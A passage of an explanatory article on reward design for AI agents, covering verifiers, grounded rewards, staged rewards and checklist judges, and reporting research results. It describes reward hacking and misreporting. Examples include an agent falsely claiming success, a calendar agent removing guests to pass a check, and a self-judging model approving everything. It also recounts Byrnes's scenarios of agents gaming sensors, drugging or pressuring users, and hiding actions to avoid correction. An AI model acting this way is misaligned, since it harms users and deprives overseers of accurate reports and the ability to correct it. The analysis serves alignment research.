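| Imitation | 36.9 | 34.7 | 59.3 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 31.9 | 30.7 | 59.3 |
| Imitation, then TIPO | 46.2 | 22.7 | 66.7 |

DPO reduced both kinds of behaviour, while TIPO increased the suitable kind and reduced the other. But the percentages in the last column imply a test set of only 27 tasks, so TIPO's lead over DPO in that column is two tasks. The study also reports a "success rate" of about 65% for every trained version, which measures how closely the agent's steps matched an annotator's, not how often the agent completed its task.

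TIPO worked better when the two users' choices were explicit, such as whether to save a file on the phone or in the cloud. It worked worst on purchases and bookings, where their preferences show up in smaller trade-offs, such as whether to reuse stored details.

Explicit choices are also the easiest for a program to check. The phone's final state includes which permissions an app has and whether the account is still logged in. A better verifier could score much of this behaviour, and the rules behind TIPO's weights are a good starting point for building one. But the verifier would also need information about what the user wants, which the phone's state doesn't contain.

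### What the final state leaves out

Privacy is one of several things that a check of the final state can miss. For each, the question is whether the developer could fix the problem with a better program.

Side effects are the easiest to fix. Abrich's duplicate payment requests went unnoticed until one extra line of code counted them. A log of sent notifications would show that an agent had moved the wrong meeting and then moved it back. A program can check anything the environment records, once the developer has decided which changes are acceptable.

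A program can also check whether an agent had permission to act, if someone has written down the rule. The model trained for ThinkingBox stopped changing a hotel booking without a manager's approval, and its reward came entirely from programs. Unwritten permissions are harder to check. A user who asks for a restaurant booking may or may not be happy for the agent to share their phone number, and the database looks the same in both cases.

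A check of files or records doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so it can't score honest reporting. In *AgentRewardBench*, for example, one agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded.

An agent's report may also leave out an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. A developer could test for this by deleting a file and requiring the agent to list missing files in a fixed part of its report. A program could then compare the list with what was deleted. Some tasks should have no missing files, so that the agent can't earn the reward by always listing one. Free text is harder to check because someone has to decide whether a vague sentence admits the problem. The test also can't cover obstacles the developer didn't foresee.

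Research agents make many more claims that need checking. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that an agent can complete a manuscript whose main result it picked from many attempts. A program could count those attempts from a complete log, but not from the manuscript alone. Code was public for 83% of the 24 systems the paper examined, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

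It is hard to check whether an agent knows when to refuse a request. In some τ-bench tasks, for example, an agent that does nothing may leave the database in the same state as one that rightly refuses. A program could require the agent to name the policy that forbids the request. A judge could read the refusal instead, but judges and reward models often make mistakes on refusals.

Whether an agent should ask a question depends partly on the user. Suppose the agent is 80% sure which design review the user wants to move. If the harm of moving the wrong one is 1 and the burden of a question that settles the matter is c, the expected harm of guessing is 0.2, so the agent should ask when c is below 0.2. A developer can measure how often the agent guesses correctly, but c depends on the user's patience, which the calendar doesn't record.

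Taste is the hardest to turn into a program. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a badly written summary that gets full reward because the program checks only that it is under 300 words. In the paper's early experiments, training on such checks alone made the model's answers worse by the standard of human preferences. More rules could catch specific faults, such as repeated sentences, but they would not define a good summary. Learned rewards have trouble here too, since even the best judges in OSReward were poor at grading how well a successful attempt had served the user.

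### Rewards from consequences

One response to these gaps is to measure what happens after the task. Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They criticise what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before seeing its effects. In their view, this limits the agent's performance, because the agent can't learn a strategy whose value the expert doesn't recognise. *Grounded* rewards, by contrast, come from the environment. An agent that tutors a language student could learn from the student's exam results, and an agent that designs materials could learn from their measured strength.

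People can also provide grounded rewards, such as a user's report that a cake tasted good or a colleague's complaint that she can't attend the moved meeting. An expert who approves a recipe before anyone has baked the cake is prejudging the result, and so, usually, is a labeller who chooses between two transcripts.

Silver and Sutton recognise that a single signal such as profit or exam results won't produce an agent that does whatever its user wants. They propose a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

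The user can also say how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. At the lower level of training, the agent learns to increase the current combination of signals, and at the upper level, the user's feedback changes that combination. Suppose the reward is 0.5 × sleep + 0.5 × steps, with both measured on the same scale. If the user complains of exhaustion, the network might change the reward to 0.8 × sleep + 0.2 × steps. The main attraction of the proposal is that a few complaints could redirect a large amount of learning.

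This is still a learned reward in the terms used so far, because a neural network computes the score. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it relies on measurements of what happened, such as hours of sleep, instead of an opinion about the agent's advice.

Learning from consequences works best when they appear quickly and someone can measure them. A user who shares their contacts with an app may never find out what the app did with them. An agent that waited for evidence of harm would learn very little from such cases, so a judgement made in advance, such as "don't share contacts unless the task requires it", is much more useful. Judging in advance is also more useful for actions that can't be undone, because the agent would otherwise have to cause the damage before learning from it.

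*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog essay, agrees that agents need signals from real outcomes but objects that the proposal neglects learning from others through language. In the phone example, a user can state a privacy preference in one sentence, while an agent might need many attempts to infer it from satisfaction scores.

### Choosing what to measure

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that reinforcement learning agents are likely to become very powerful, but argues that the plan for steering them would fail. In the fitness example, he argues, an agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

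Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could then pressure the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes also considers the two-level version, which he interprets as a system that adjusts the weights on, say, 100 measurements in response to the user's approval. If every possible set of weights rewards some dangerous behaviour, choosing among them more carefully doesn't help.

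Developers already deal with problems like this by watching what the agent does and correcting the reward. Silver and Sutton expect such corrections to continue. They think signs of human concern could prompt a change to the reward before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources, though they acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes accepts that this works for current systems and will keep working for some time. He expects it to fail once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by hiding what they are doing.

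The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can still correct the agent when its reward turns out to be wrong. Smaller versions of the first step in Byrnes's argument are common, as when a calendar agent removes busy guests to pass a check. The claim that every combination of signals would be dangerous is more speculative. Byrnes supports it with examples and assumes an agent with far more freedom than one that works in a sandbox and starts over after each attempt.

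One reader replied that developers may have to solve most reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, which would also make those systems safer. Byrnes answered that companies can probably train current models not to lie and cheat flagrantly, the same way they train them to get mathematics right. He is concerned about future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part.

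Byrnes also considers limiting the reward to a short period, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. This would reduce the incentive for elaborate schemes but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects reward hacking to return as a serious problem because developers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. But many developers now write part of the reward in natural language and have a model apply it. Byrnes anticipated this kind of answer in the earlier post, arguing that a learned component inside the reward may change how an agent games it but won't prevent the gaming.

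### A different reward for each stage

Developers who train chat models already use several kinds of reward. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in successive stages, each with its own reward.

| Stage | Main reward | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Score for the whole answer | 72-billion-parameter reward model |
| Following instructions | 1 if the answer meets the stated constraints | Program |
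| Mathematics | 1 if the final answer is right | Program |
| Competitive programming | 1 if the code passes every test | Program |
| Software repair | Similarity to the human fix | Program for exact matches, judge for the rest |

The team trained the reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, about 46,000 of which came from two public collections of human annotations. They made others by pairing a good answer from a weaker model with a bad one from a stronger model, which they had given a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. The bad answer was fluent but missed the point of the original prompt, so the pair was harder for the reward model to judge than one with an obviously poor answer.

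The team left mathematics and competitive programming out of the preference stage because programs give more reliable rewards for them. When they included mathematics prompts in an early experiment, accuracy on a competition test fell by 2%.

The software repair stage is an exception because tests exist for many of its tasks. But running them requires a separate software container for each attempt, which had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 tasks. Wang and colleagues instead asked a judge whether the model's patch did the same thing as the human fix, and used the judge's probability of "yes" as the reward. The model wrote each patch as a single answer, with the relevant files already in its prompt, so this stage didn't train it to explore a repository over many steps.

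Training on preferences and training on checkable instructions had conflicting effects on the 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows its scores on ArenaHard, where a judge compares open-ended answers, and on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers meet constraints such as word limits.

| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| Human preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 |
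| Following instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| All stages | 87.9 | 90.2 |

The model's IFEval score fell 20.7 points during the preference stage. The researchers attribute this partly to the reward model, which rewarded qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict constraints. The next stage raised the IFEval score above its earlier level and lowered the ArenaHard score by only about two points. Developers can therefore train for both human preferences and strict instruction following, but they need to measure both after every stage.

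The models that always reason before answering needed a combined reward in the instruction stage:

- constraints met: reward = 1 + sigmoid(z)
- constraints not met: reward = 0

Here z is how many standard deviations the reward model's score is above the group's average, and the sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A summary that keeps to the word limit earns 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below. A summary that is too long earns 0, however well written it is. Some researchers recommend the same kind of strict gate for software repair. With the gated reward, the 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 56.2 to 81.3, while its ArenaHard score fell from 93.1 to 90.2.

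### Written criteria

A developer can also break an instruction into a list of written criteria and have a judge check each one. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instructions with several requirements. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt before training, and a second model then judged each answer against every item. The reward was the share of items the answer met. For example, if a prompt sets the number of bullet points, requires one keyword and bans another, an answer that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

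The experiment used instructions that a program could also check, to measure how much the learned reward lost. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.9 on IFEval before training. After training, it scored 84.2 when a 20-billion-parameter model judged the items, 85.0 with a 120-billion-parameter judge, and 88.9 with the exact program.

Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the checklists rather than the judge. In a shorter comparison with the larger judge, DeepSeek-R1's checklists led to a score of 84.0. Replacing them with the true constraints raised it to 86.6, and also replacing the judge with the exact program raised it only to 87.2. The loss from imperfect checklists may be larger for tasks where nobody knows the full list of criteria.

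Checklists also make judging easier. When the larger judge gave one verdict on a whole answer, it accepted 55% of correct answers and 29% of wrong ones. When it judged checklist items one at a time, it accepted 86% of the items that the answer met and 29% of those it didn't. The difference between the two acceptance rates, which determines how much signal remains despite random errors, rose from 0.26 to 0.57. Averaging the verdicts also reduces noise. With four items and independent errors, the largest possible variance of the reward falls from 0.25 to 0.0625.

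The disadvantage of checklists is that failed answers earn partial credit. Dash and colleagues prove a condition under which a checklist still gives a more accurate update than a single verdict. With four items and the larger judge's measured error rates, the condition holds for a failed answer that meets one item but not for one that meets two or three. Checklists can help even when the condition isn't met, but an agent that does most of a task well and gets one part badly wrong may earn a lot of reward.

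How a reward combines its criteria matters most for permissions. An agent that meets nine criteria out of ten but changes a booking without approval scores 0.9 if the reward is an average. ThinkingBox multiplies its checks, so the same attempt would score 0. Multiplication is safer for rules that the agent must never break, while averages suit qualities that come in degrees, such as clear writing.

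Dash and colleagues also tried using the policy as its own judge, which avoids running a second model. Training could then raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. Without safeguards, the model learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. Training had changed how the model applied the written criteria, even though the criteria themselves stayed the same. Byrnes warned of a similar problem with learned components in general.

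The researchers then trained the judge on labelled examples and on the policy's recent answers, took several votes on each item, and penalised "yes" votes on answers that had failed overall. With these safeguards, the score rose to 77.0 after 100 steps. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the roughly 11 points the model gained in 500 steps with a separate, stronger judge.
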